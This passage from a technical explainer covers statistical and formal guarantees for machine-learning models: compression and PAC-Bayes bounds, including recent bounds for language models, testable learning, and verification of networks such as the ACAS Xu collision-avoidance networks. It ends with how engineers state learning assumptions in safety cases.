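If the engineer fixes K candidates in advance, the remedy is to let the limit for each one fail with a probability of only 0.05/K. The chance that any of the limits fails is then at most 5%. For a candidate that makes no mistakes, the limit becomes

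(ln K + ln 20)/n

With 1,000 candidates and 3,000 trials, this is 0.33% instead of 0.1%.

The correction is larger when the engineer uses each result to design the next model. Suppose the engineer does this 20 times, learning only whether each new model beat the best one so far. The 20 answers have about a million possible combinations, and each could lead to a different final model. K is therefore about a million, and the limit for a clean test rises to 0.56%. If the engineer sees exact scores or studies individual mistakes, the number of possible paths grows much faster. It is safer to use one set for development and keep another unused until the final model is ready.

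### Compression bounds

Training also uses data to choose a model from an enormous number of candidates. A similar correction can still give a useful limit on the model's error if it doesn't treat all the candidates equally.

Before seeing the data, give every possible model h a share P(h), so that the shares add up to at most 1. Then let the limit for h fail with probability δ × P(h). The probability that any limit fails is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

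R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Here R(h) is the true error and R̂(h) is the error on the n training examples. The bound grows with ln(1/P(h)), which accounts for having selected this particular model, and with ln(1/δ), which accounts for the required confidence. If all the shares are equal, ln(1/P(h)) is the logarithm of the number of models in the class, as in the earlier bound for finite classes.

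A better choice is to give larger shares to models with short descriptions. If a compression program fixed in advance can store the model in C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The engineer pays for the size of the compressed model, however many parameters the architecture has. The table shows the result for a yes-or-no task with 20,000 training examples, a training error of 5% and 95% confidence:

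| Compressed size | Added to the training error | Upper limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 bits | 8.5 points | 13.5% |
| 4,000 bits | 26.4 points | 31.4% |
| 16,000 bits | 52.7 points | 57.7% |

The last row is for a network with 1,000 uncompressed 16-bit parameters. Its limit is worse than guessing. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes most vacuous bounds to the immense number of parameters in modern models.

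The formula also separates learning from memorising. A network that has memorised 20,000 random labels has a training error of zero, but it generally takes about 20,000 bits to describe, so the limit on its true error is 59%. If a network with the same architecture has instead found a simple rule, its description can be much shorter and its limit lower.

The shares must not depend on the sample. An engineer who adapts a pretrained network can count only the bits that describe the changes to its original weights, provided the pretraining data didn't include the examples used to compute the bound.

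### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from one model to a probability distribution over models. The engineer fixes a distribution P before seeing the data, called the prior, and training produces another distribution Q, called the posterior. Bazinet and colleagues give a standard version, which David McAllester introduced and Andreas Maurer tightened:

average of R over Q ≤ average of R̂ over Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

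KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It measures how far training has moved Q from the prior P. If Q contains only one model, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)), the same term that appears in the compression bound.

The penalty, KL(Q‖P), can be much smaller when many models work. Suppose a tenth of all models drawn from P do well on the training data, and Q picks at random among them. Then KL(Q‖P) is ln 10, or about 2.3, even if each model would take millions of bits to describe. This is how PAC-Bayes bounds account for training finding some kinds of model much more easily than others. However, the guarantee applies to the average error of models drawn from Q, and most products use a single fixed model.

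### Results for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) computed the first useful bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treated each document as one independent example. Because a training set contains far fewer documents than words, they had to compress the models so severely that the compressed models often produced ungrammatical text. The bound for the uncompressed model was vacuous.

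Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) removed much of this restriction in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Because tokens in a document are not independent, they used a theorem that allows each item in a sequence to depend on earlier ones. This let them count each of the 1.2 trillion tokens in a text collection as a data point. They could then bound the error of publicly available versions of Meta's LLaMA2 with each parameter rounded to two bits.

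Their bound applies to the average error if someone kept every context in the text collection and redrew only the next token, so it doesn't cover new contexts.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the same kind of quantity for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their typical example has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and three bits per parameter, and its loss on the training text is about 2. The bound adds 1.8, made up of:

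- about 1.2 for the amount of information in the parameters;
- about 0.5 for limiting the loss on the model's worst predictions;
- about 0.1 for the damage done by rounding the parameters;
- about 0.03 for the variation in loss from token to token.

The last two parts shrink as models grow, so larger models have tighter bounds. A loss of 2 corresponds to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, while the guaranteed loss of 3.8 corresponds to choosing among about 45.

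Two papers from 2026 bound error rates on practical tasks. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained the model using many adjustable weights, then trained a second copy to imitate the result using very few adjustable numbers. This works because the penalty in the formula depends only on the final model, not on the search that led to it. The second copy kept between 84% and 97% of the first one's accuracy.

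In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapt five models that classify a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. They describe their changes to one 8-billion-parameter model in as few as 80 bits. Choosing the best of K configurations after seeing the results adds only log₂K bits.

| Work | Model | Quantity in the bound | Guarantee | Comparison |
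|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues (2023) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters, severely compressed | Wrong next-token predictions in new documents | At most 96.4% | Guessing: 99.99% |
| Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | Wrong next-token predictions in known contexts | At most 47.5% | Guessing: 99.99% |
| Lotfi and colleagues (2024) | LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | Wrong next-token predictions in known contexts | At most 58.3% | Guessing: 99.99% |
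| Finzi and colleagues | Typical values | Loss per token in known contexts | At most about 3.8 | Guessing: about 11 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | Accuracy on new problems | 6 to 11 points below measured accuracy | 9 to 51 points above the original model |
| Lamb and colleagues | Five safety classifiers, about 300,000 examples | Wrong decisions on new answers | At most 16.9% to 22.6% | Standard fine-tuning: vacuous |

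The larger LLaMA2 model fits the text better than the smaller one but has a worse guarantee. The compression formula adds about 20 points to the larger model's training error to account for its size, compared with about 6 points for the smaller model.

For the safety classifiers, 80 bits would add only about 1 percentage point to the error bound with 300,000 examples, so most of the bound comes from mistakes the classifiers actually make. The heavy compression raised their test error by 2.1 to 6.7 points compared with standard fine-tuning. With the smallest dataset (792 examples), the bounds were looser but still not vacuous.

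### Choosing between a test set and a training-set bound

In most projects, a held-out test set gives a tighter limit. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reports that even the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from held-out data. With 1,000 held-out examples and a measured error of 16%, the binomial upper limit on the true error is about 18%, whatever the model's size. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, the penalty for the model's size also disappears if the engineer chose the model independently of the data.

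Bounds based on the training data are most useful when labels are so scarce that the engineer wants to train on all of them. They can also show why a model generalises, whereas a test set only measures how well it does.

Bazinet and colleagues offer a way to combine the two for a model that is too large to compress. The engineer trains a simpler model with a good compression bound, then counts how often the two models disagree on fresh inputs, which don't need labels. The large model can be wrong only when the simple one is wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most the sum of those two rates. Suppose the limit on the simple model's error is 13.5%, and the models disagree on 20 of 1,000 fresh inputs. The binomial limit on their disagreement is 2.9%, so the large model's error is at most 16.4%. Each limit can fail 5% of the time, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

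### Testing the assumption behind a learning algorithm

All the methods so far bound a model's error, but they don't show whether another model in the class would have been much better. Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to find a model nearly as good as the best one in the class, but only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as the normal distribution.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) address this in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*. They pair the learner with a tester that examines a sample and either accepts or rejects it. The pair must meet two conditions:

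- **Composability:** whatever the true distribution, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner returns a model more than ε worse than the best in the class. Later papers call this soundness.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs do follow the assumed distribution, the tester will probably accept. Without this condition, a tester could reject everything.

Their main example is the class of halfspaces, models that output 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. When some labels are wrong, every known method for finding a nearly best halfspace over n input variables takes exponential time in the worst case. If the inputs are normally distributed, the time grows only as a power of n for any fixed ε.

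The learner approximates the boundary with a polynomial, which works whenever certain averages, called moments, are close to those of a normal distribution. The inputs therefore don't have to be exactly normal, which no finite sample can prove. The tester computes the averages of products such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₁⁴ and compares them with their values under the normal distribution, which are 1, 0 and 3. If one input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, its average is 0 and its average square is 1, as for a normal input. But its average fourth power is 1 instead of 3, so the tester rejects the sample.

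An ordinary test set can't replace this tester. Suppose the learner aims to come within 0.01 of the best halfspace's error, and its model has a test error of 0.25. That could mean either that the inputs violated the assumption and a much better halfspace exists, or that the assumption holds and every halfspace has an error of at least 0.24.

The extra check can add a lot of computing time. For monotone functions of n yes-or-no inputs, known learners take time on the order of 2^√n, apart from smaller factors in the exponent, if all inputs are equally likely. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester-learner pair needs time exponential in n itself. Even for halfspaces, their algorithm takes time roughly n^(1/ε⁴), which other researchers later improved to n^(1/ε²). With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, the improved figure is still about 10^100, so these algorithms are mainly of theoretical interest.

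Faster methods exist for a weaker goal, described in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025), which allows the error to be a constant multiple of the best possible, plus ε. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) extends the approach to assumptions about wrong labels as well as inputs. According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), most of these methods still combine checking moments with fitting polynomials.

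A related problem is to check, before training a halfspace, whether any halfspace fits. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) explains that existing tests either need about as much data as learning does or rely on an assumption about the inputs that nobody can verify in practice. It develops a type of test meant to avoid both problems.

### Checking someone else's training

A customer who receives a model from a developer may want evidence that it is nearly the best in its class, without repeating the training. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) credits Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff with formalising this problem as PAC verification. A verifier with a small amount of data exchanges messages with a prover, who has more data or computing power but may be dishonest. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier, and a dishonest one should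 almost never get a bad model accepted, whatever messages it sends.

The verifier can estimate the model's error from a small test set. It is harder to show that no other model in the class does much better, and the prover helps with this.

In the original pressure example, suppose a developer delivers the threshold at 0.25, which has an error of 0.275. To show that other thresholds are not much better, the developer sends the number 0.5 and claims that 25% of all readings are below 0.5 with the label 1 and another 25% are at or above 0.5 with the label 0. Any threshold at or above 0.5 gets the first group wrong, and any threshold below 0.5 gets the second group wrong. If both claims are true, every threshold has an error of at least 0.25, and the delivered one is within 0.025 of the best. The customer can check this by estimating three probabilities, without searching for a threshold.

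This saves little data for a single threshold, which is already easy to learn, but it saves more for classes with many thresholds. Goldwasser and colleagues found one class for which the verifier needs far less data than a learner, and another for which it needs almost as much. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that Mutreja and Shafer extended the method to other statistical algorithms. They also proved that for a class with VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d examples. For d = 10,000, that is on the order of 100 examples, while learning takes on the order of 10,000. These protocols cover mathematically simple classes, so they don't yet give a customer a way to check a large neural network.

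### When the inputs change

All these guarantees apply only to the distribution the sample was drawn from, so a model can pass every test at one site and still fail at another, as in the alarm example.

Lamb and colleagues write that the safety classifiers would need a new calculation after changes such as a different chatbot, a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot) or a change in what users ask. Zhu and colleagues write that their bounds also fail when the subject matter changes, unless the engineer has labelled examples from the new conditions. With such examples, an ordinary test-set limit applies again.

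Testable learning is sometimes possible with unlabelled examples. *Testable Testing* (2026) cites work on a version for distribution shift, in which the tester compares labelled training data with unlabelled inputs from the new conditions before it accepts. But the guarantee is useful only if some model in the class works well under both the old and new conditions, and the tester can't verify that from unlabelled inputs.

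## Proving closeness to the target over a whole region

An engineer can prove a bound on the largest gap between the model's output and the target's anywhere in a region, rather than bounding the average loss. The proof covers every input in the region, even those that almost never occur. A statistical bound limits how often the model is wrong, but it can't rule out a single dangerous input that no test included.

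Proving that a model stays close to its target over a whole region requires something to compare the model with. Van Wesel and Goodloe write that formal verification starts from a mathematically precise specification, which is almost impossible to write for a machine-learning program. Writing one becomes possible when the target already exists in another form, such as a lookup table, an equation or a simulator. They mention a proposal to replace the large lookup tables in aircraft fuel measurement systems with neural networks. Such a network stops changing when its training ends, so engineers can verify it much like ordinary software.

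No table or equation defines which photographs show a pedestrian. For such a target, an engineer can prove only that the model has certain stated properties. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson recommend deriving these properties from the requirements, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*. One such property is that a slight change in brightness never changes the label. But a model that gives every photograph the same label also has this property, so proving it is no evidence that the labels are right.

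Some researchers get around the missing reference by training a second network to generate the images a camera would produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that did this for automatic emergency braking and checked a safety property for every image the generator could produce. The proof covers only the generator's images, so measurement on held-out images is still needed to check whether they match what a real camera would see.

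### Checking a grid of points

The simplest proof compares the model and the target on a grid, then uses their Lipschitz constants (the largest factors by which they magnify a change in the input) to cover the space between the grid points. Suppose the model's constant is 3 and the target's is 2. Moving the input by a distance r then changes the gap between them by at most 5r. If every input in the region is within 0.01 of a grid point, and the largest gap on the grid is 0.04, then everywhere

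gap ≤ 0.04 + (3 + 2) × 0.01 = 0.09

If the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate, neighbouring grid points can be 0.02 apart, so a unit cube needs 50 along each side. The full grid has 50² = 2,500 points in two dimensions and 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10^10, in six. If the target is a simulator that takes one second per run, the six-dimensional check would take about 495 years. Lowering the bound from 0.09 to 0.05 would require a grid five times finer in every direction, or about 2.4 × 10^14 points in six dimensions.

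The target's Lipschitz constant has to come from knowledge of the system, because the steepest slope between any two samples is only a lower limit on the steepest slope anywhere. If the true constant were 20 instead of 2, the gap could be as large as 0.27. A target that jumps, as an alarm does at its threshold, has no Lipschitz constant.

### Interval propagation and branch-and-bound

For the network itself, verifiers have better tools than a single constant. Interval propagation starts with a range for each input and works out a range for each neuron in turn, up to the output. Suppose a network with one input and two neurons controls a valve:

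N(x) = σ(x + 1) − σ(x), for x between −1 and 1

Here σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. An output of 0 closes the valve and an output of 1 opens it fully. The output must stay between −0.1 and 1.1.

| Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Output, by intervals | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
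| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |

The network meets the requirement, but interval propagation over the whole range can't prove it. An output of −1 would need the first neuron at 0 and the second at 1, which never happens for the same x. Interval propagation can't rule out that output because it treats the two neurons as independent.

Branch-and-bound splits the range and retries the proof on each part. It proves the requirement for x from −1 to 0, so that half needs no further splitting. In the other half, a part of width w gives an output between 1 − w and 1 + w, so w has to be at most 0.1. Repeated halving achieves this with 16 parts.

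*BaB-prob* (2025) describes a tighter method, linear bound propagation, which uses linear functions of the input as bounds. In the valve example, the first neuron is exactly x + 1, and the second is at least x and at most (x + 1)/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives an output between (x + 1)/2 and 1, and therefore between 0 and 1. This proves the requirement without splitting.

In larger networks, linear bounds are rarely exact, so verifiers combine them with branch-and-bound. They can split the range of an input or split on whether a particular neuron is on or off. Once every neuron's state is settled, a ReLU network is linear and the bounds become exact. But n unsettled neurons have up to 2^n combinations of states, and the general problem is NP-hard.

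### Networks that suit interval analysis

How well interval propagation works depends on the network's weights as well as on the function it computes. A single neuron can also compute the valve function, as 1 − σ(−x). For this version, interval propagation over the whole range gives the exact output range, between 0 and 1.

In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for every continuous target on a bounded region and every ε > 0, some ReLU network stays within ε of the target. Interval propagation through that network over any box of inputs also gives bounds within ε of the target's true minimum and maximum there. This result is known as interval universal approximation. Like the ordinary universal approximation theorem, it doesn't show that training will find such a network. The proof builds the network from small bumps on a grid, so the network's size grows quickly with the number of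 inputs.

The network also needs enough layers. With one input and one hidden layer, each neuron's contribution to the output either never falls or never rises as x increases. The width of the output interval for the whole input range is therefore the sum of the widths for its parts. If the network's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, the interval for each half must be at least 1 wide, so the interval for the whole input range is at least 2 wide. If the output rises and falls ten times, the interval is at least 20 wide, although the output stays between 0 and 1.

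More layers remove this obstacle, but others remain. Baader, Müller and colleagues later proved that no ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs gets exact bounds from interval propagation on every box. Linear bounds that treat one neuron at a time have the same limitation. An engineer who needs exact bounds for such functions has to split the region or use a method that takes more computation.

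### Networks in place of the ACAS Xu tables

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. For each encounter with another aircraft, it either reports no conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers computed a score for each of these five options in advance and stored the scores in lookup tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables of 944 megabytes, each covering nearly 90 million encounters.

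To save memory, researchers trained 45 networks to imitate the tables. Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes, according to *Reluplex* (2017). Certifying the system had previously involved 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every input to a continuous network. *Reluplex* introduced a verifier of the same name, the first of its kind designed for deep networks, and used it to check ten properties on some of the 45 networks, such as which advice the network should give when the other aircraft is far away.

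Boniol and colleagues later checked the same ten properties on the complete tables. Four failed on at least one table, including properties that Reluplex had proved for some of the networks. The two checks don't cover exactly the same encounters, but the result shows why proving that a network satisfies a property is different from proving that it matches the table. If the table violates a property, a network can't both satisfy the property and match the table, so someone has to decide which of the two is the specification.

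They also compared five of the networks directly with the tables. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the entries where there is no conflict, but only 57% to 70% of those where the advice is to turn. Most entries are of the first kind, so an average over the whole table would have hidden the lower agreement on turns.

Another approach is to prove that the aircraft stay apart, whether or not the network matches the table. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, used verifiers to bound the advice that networks inspired by the ACAS X family could give, then calculated every way an encounter could unfold. The networks were provably safe under certain limits on how the aircraft move, but some encounters could become unsafe when those limits were loosened. The proof therefore depends on a model of the aircraft as well as the network.

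### Keeping the table where the network fails

A hybrid design guarantees agreement with the table even though the network makes mistakes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 version by Damour and colleagues. They fixed the aircraft speeds and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, then divided the remaining three inputs into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a verifier checked whether all the advice the network could give was consistent with the table. Where the verifier couldn't confirm this, the system kept the table entries and used them instead of the network.

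Checking can take minutes or days. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), a talk from Airbus, reports that a fast verifier, which sometimes gives no answer, took 15 minutes to show that one ACAS Xu network was stable in 74% of 304,000 boxes. A complete verifier, which gives an answer for every box, took 198 hours. For another network, the fast verifier succeeded in 84% of the boxes and the complete one took nine hours, so the time depends on the network as well as the verifier.

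Christensen and colleagues built a simpler version for two open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. They ran each network on every point in its table and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong:

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
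| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every point by construction. A worse network only needs more corrections. There is no estimation error because the training set contains every case. The researchers didn't hold back a test set, and they welcomed overfitting.

The guarantee holds only at the table's points. For any other input, the system uses the nearest point, while the original implementations interpolate between points, so their outputs can differ. The boxes of the 2021 design also cover the space between points. The full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system instead of 53,792.

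Boniol and colleagues store the table as a binary decision diagram instead of a network. The diagram is a graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, in which identical branches share one copy. The diagrams take between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes per table and reproduce every piece of advice exactly. They leave out the costs used to choose the advice, so they can't yet handle encounters with several aircraft at once. They are still a useful comparison for anyone who wants to compress a table with machine learning, because if an exact method is small enough, there is no need to justify either of the two assumptions behind machine learning.

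### A braking-distance model that never underestimates

A network doesn't need to match its target exactly when errors in one direction are harmless. The reference models for calculating an aircraft's braking distance can be too large or slow to run on board, so Airbus has studied networks as substitutes, or surrogates. An overestimate of the distance is inconvenient, but an underestimate could send the aircraft off the end of the runway.

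Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, prove that a network never underestimates its reference, provided the reference never falls when an input rises. Their method divides the region into boxes. In each box, let y be the corner where every input is lowest and y′ the corner where every input is highest. The network N is also built so that it never falls when an input rises, and the engineer checks that N(y) is at least f(y′), where f is the reference. Then for every x in the box

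N(x) ≥ N(y) ≥ f(y′) ≥ f(x)

Suppose the reference gives 1,000 metres at a landing speed of 60 metres per second and 1,034 metres at 61. If the network gives at least 1,034 metres at 60, it can't underestimate the distance at any speed in between. The proof needs no Lipschitz constant, and it works even if the reference jumps.

Non-negative weights keep a network monotone, but with ReLU neurons they also make it convex. Its slope can then never decrease, so it can't follow a curve that levels off. Gauffriau and colleagues used an S-shaped activation function instead.

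They tested the method on a simulation with six inputs, which they describe only as a complex physical phenomenon of an aircraft. Ducoffe's talk on braking distance gives the same errors for the first two networks in the table below. The training set had 150,000 points on a grid:

| Network | Typical error (root mean square) | Test cases without underestimation | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
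| Ordinary, trained on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Monotone, with the condition checked on the grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |

The guarantee made the typical error about 94 times as large. A grid of 150,000 points over six inputs has only about seven values per input, so f(y′) can be far above f(y). A finer grid would tighten the estimate but would need far more points. The proof adds little error compared with the second row, but that comparison may understate the increase, because a margin much smaller than 300 might also have passed the tests. Gauffriau and colleagues considered the results acceptable for the application. The network stores 17,088 numbers, about a tenth the size of the dataset.

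*A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* gives a statistical guarantee instead. The method raises all of a network's outputs by a fixed amount and bounds the probability that the result is still too low. In Ducoffe's braking-distance example, that probability was at most 0.04%, with a confidence of 1 − 10^−9. The guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the reference, but it holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

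### Neural abstractions of physical systems

When the reference is an equation of motion, a certified network can help to prove that the system itself is safe. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, consider systems described by dx/dt = f(x). They train a network N to approximate f, then prove that N differs from f by at most ε at every point in a region. Every path that the system can take within the region is then also a possible path of

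dx/dt = N(x) + d, where d can be any disturbance of size at most ε

To see why, set d to f(x) − N(x) at each moment. If no path of the simplified system reaches a dangerous state, no path of the original does. The reverse doesn't hold, because the simplified system allows paths that the original doesn't.

A small ε doesn't mean that N alone predicts the system well over time. If f has Lipschitz constant L, two paths that start together can be this far apart after time T:

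(ε/L) × (e^(LT) − 1)

For ε = 0.01, L = 2 and T = 3, that is about 2.0, or 200 times ε. The safety proof therefore has to account for every possible disturbance, not just the path N predicts.

To find a suitable network, Abate and colleagues alternate between training and proof. After each round of training, a solver searches the whole region for a point where the error exceeds ε. If it finds one, they add that point and others near it to the training data and train again. If it proves that no such point exists, the network is certified.

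The method proved safety for all six systems tested, using networks with at most 28 neurons. Flow\*, an established tool that works on the equations directly, verified only two, though it was faster on both. The systems it couldn't verify included two whose slopes are unbounded at some points.

The solver was the main bottleneck, and Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, replace it with a method that splits the region into boxes. In each box, they approximate f by a linear function and bound the remainder, so the verifier only has to compare the network with the linear function. For example, if f(x) = x² and the box runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the tangent at 0.5 is x − 0.25, and x² is above it by at most 0.01. If the network computes x − 0.23 in this box, its error is at most 0.02. Halving the box's width reduces the bound on the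 remainder to a quarter, whereas halving the spacing in the grid method only halves the allowance for the space between points.

With this method, they certified networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons on ten systems. The largest, a spacecraft with seven variables, took 95 seconds on a desktop computer. The earlier solver exceeded its one-hour limit on eight of the ten. On a water-tank model that both could certify, the earlier solver took 459 seconds and the new method took 0.56 seconds.

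One of their examples shows that a network can have a low average error and still make large errors at some points. A network that predicted 50 future steps of a simple system had a mean squared error of only 0.002 on held-out data. The verifier certified an error of at most 0.1 for 99.03% of the region, but it also found 29 points where the error was larger. An engineer could still use such a network by keeping the system out of the uncertified parts.

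The reference can also be another network. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on the three-variable Lorenz system, then compressed it to 67,000 parameters. They checked 3.5 million boxes in 89 hours to certify that the outputs of the two networks differ by at most 0.6. This certificate does not show how closely the large network follows the Lorenz system.

### How large a problem verifiers can handle

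Developers of verifiers compare their tools each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the competition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. The organisers ran all the tools on hardware of equal cost.

The size of a network is only a rough guide to whether a verifier can handle it. Proving that tiny changes to one image don't alter its label covers only a very small region, so most neurons stay on or stay off throughout, and linear bounds remain tight. A proof of closeness to a target has to cover the whole operating range, where many more neurons can switch. In the examples above, such proofs dealt with one to seven inputs.

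Camera images have thousands of inputs, so researchers usually describe them through a few variables, such as distance and speed, and rely on an image generator for the rest. But in September 2026, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* still described the emergency-braking benchmark as an open problem, even though it has only two such variables.

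## Putting the assumptions in a safety case and monitoring them

Every test, bound and proof depends on conditions that may no longer apply once the component is in use. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and environment. It divides one overall claim into smaller ones, with evidence for each, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest step.

The two assumptions behind machine learning are easy to leave out of a safety case because engineers usually make them before they have any evidence to report. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) says that engineers choose a type of model to suit the problem and the data, "often in light of personal experience". That experience may be sound, but a reviewer can't check it. To be checkable, a claim has to state how close the model must come to the target, over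 which inputs, and what evidence supports the claim.

### How one broken assumption undermines others

Van Wesel and Goodloe arrange a system's assumptions in four layers, each of which can depend on all the layers below it. From the bottom up, they are:

- the environment, such as the slopes a car will meet;
- the platform, such as the accuracy of its sensors;
- the data, such as whether similar inputs have similar outputs;
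- the algorithm, including the assumptions that the behaviour is learnable and that the model can represent it.

Their example is an automatic gearbox whose controller learns by trial and error when to shift up, shift down or stay in gear. It knows the car's speed in whole metres per second, the engine speed in steps of 500 revolutions per minute (rpm), and the current gear. It earns a large reward for reaching 30 metres per second, divided by the time taken, and smaller rewards for its speed along the way. It receives a penalty if it takes more than 40 seconds or makes a shift that would break the gearbox. Van Wesel and Goodloe list these assumptions:

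| Layer | Assumptions in the gearbox example |
|---|---|
| Environment | Slopes are no steeper than 20%; the car moves forwards |
| Platform | The engine and gearbox work; the engine can run at 1,000 to 6,000 rpm; sensor readings are within 5% of the truth; the sensors don't fail |
| Data | Similar inputs have similar outputs; the outputs change smoothly; nobody interferes with the system |
| Algorithm | Learning converges |

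One requirement is that the controller never causes the engine to exceed 6,000 rpm. If the sensor may read 5% too low, the highest safe reading is 5,700, because the true speed could then be 6,000. Suppose the sensor reads 10% too low in very cold weather. At a true speed of 6,300 rpm it shows 5,670, and the controller treats a dangerous speed as safe. If engineers also collected the training data in the cold, the learned shifting rule contains the same error and keeps it when the weather warms up. Neither error would invalidate a proof that learning converges.

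The gearbox list has no entry for temperature, so both environment entries can be true while the platform entry about accuracy is false. A reviewer should therefore ask what each assumption in the upper layers requires of the layers below.

### The two missing entries

Van Wesel and Goodloe name learnability and adequate representation among the general assumptions of machine learning, but the gearbox list includes neither. Its only entry about the algorithm is convergence, which means the controller's estimates of future reward approach stable values. A controller whose estimates converge may still end up with a poor rule, as a learner restricted to thresholds does in the pressure example.

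The two missing entries could read as follows:

| | Learnability | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The planned training produces a shifting rule that meets the driving requirements and reaches 30 metres per second within 40 seconds | At least one rule that uses only the rounded speed, the rounded engine speed and the gear can do this |
| Evidence | How often training tried each action in each state; results of repeated training runs | The best rule for these inputs, compared in a simulator with the best rule for the car's full state |
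| Limits | The slopes, loads and temperatures met in training | The slopes, loads and gear ratios for which the simulator is accurate |

The controller stores a separate value for every action in every state, so it can represent any rule that depends only on those states. Any weakness in the representation comes from information missing from the states.

Rounding is one weakness. Suppose the engine turns at 250 rpm for each metre per second in second gear, and shifting down to first multiplies engine speed by 1.48. At 16.0 metres per second, the shift takes the engine from 4,000 to 5,920 rpm, which is allowed, but at 16.4 it takes the engine from 4,100 to 6,068 rpm, which is not. Rounding gives the controller the same input in both cases, so a safe rule must forbid the shift in both.

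The states leave out the slope, although the best gear for a flat road may be wrong on a steep hill. They also leave out the time since the last shift, although two requirements forbid shifting twice in a row or too soon. An engineer could add both to the state, but with five ranges of slope and four of elapsed time, the model would have 20 times as many states to learn about.

The safety case needs separate evidence that the behaviour is learnable. If the controller picks one of the three actions at random 10% of the time, it tries each inferior action on about 3.3% of its visits to a state. A hundred trials of such an action take about 3,000 visits, and the controller may never visit a rare state that often. The rewards also don't single out the wanted behaviour, because they don't discourage two quick shifts in a row. Van Wesel and Goodloe leave the requirement to avoid such shifts to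 a monitor that checks the sequence of actions.

### What regulators and standards ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper lists objectives for companies that want approval for a learned component, and several concern the two assumptions.

A company should "account for the bias-variance trade-off in the model family selection". EASA measures bias by the average error on the training data. This average alone doesn't show what caused the error, so the safety case also needs experiments that separate the possible causes.

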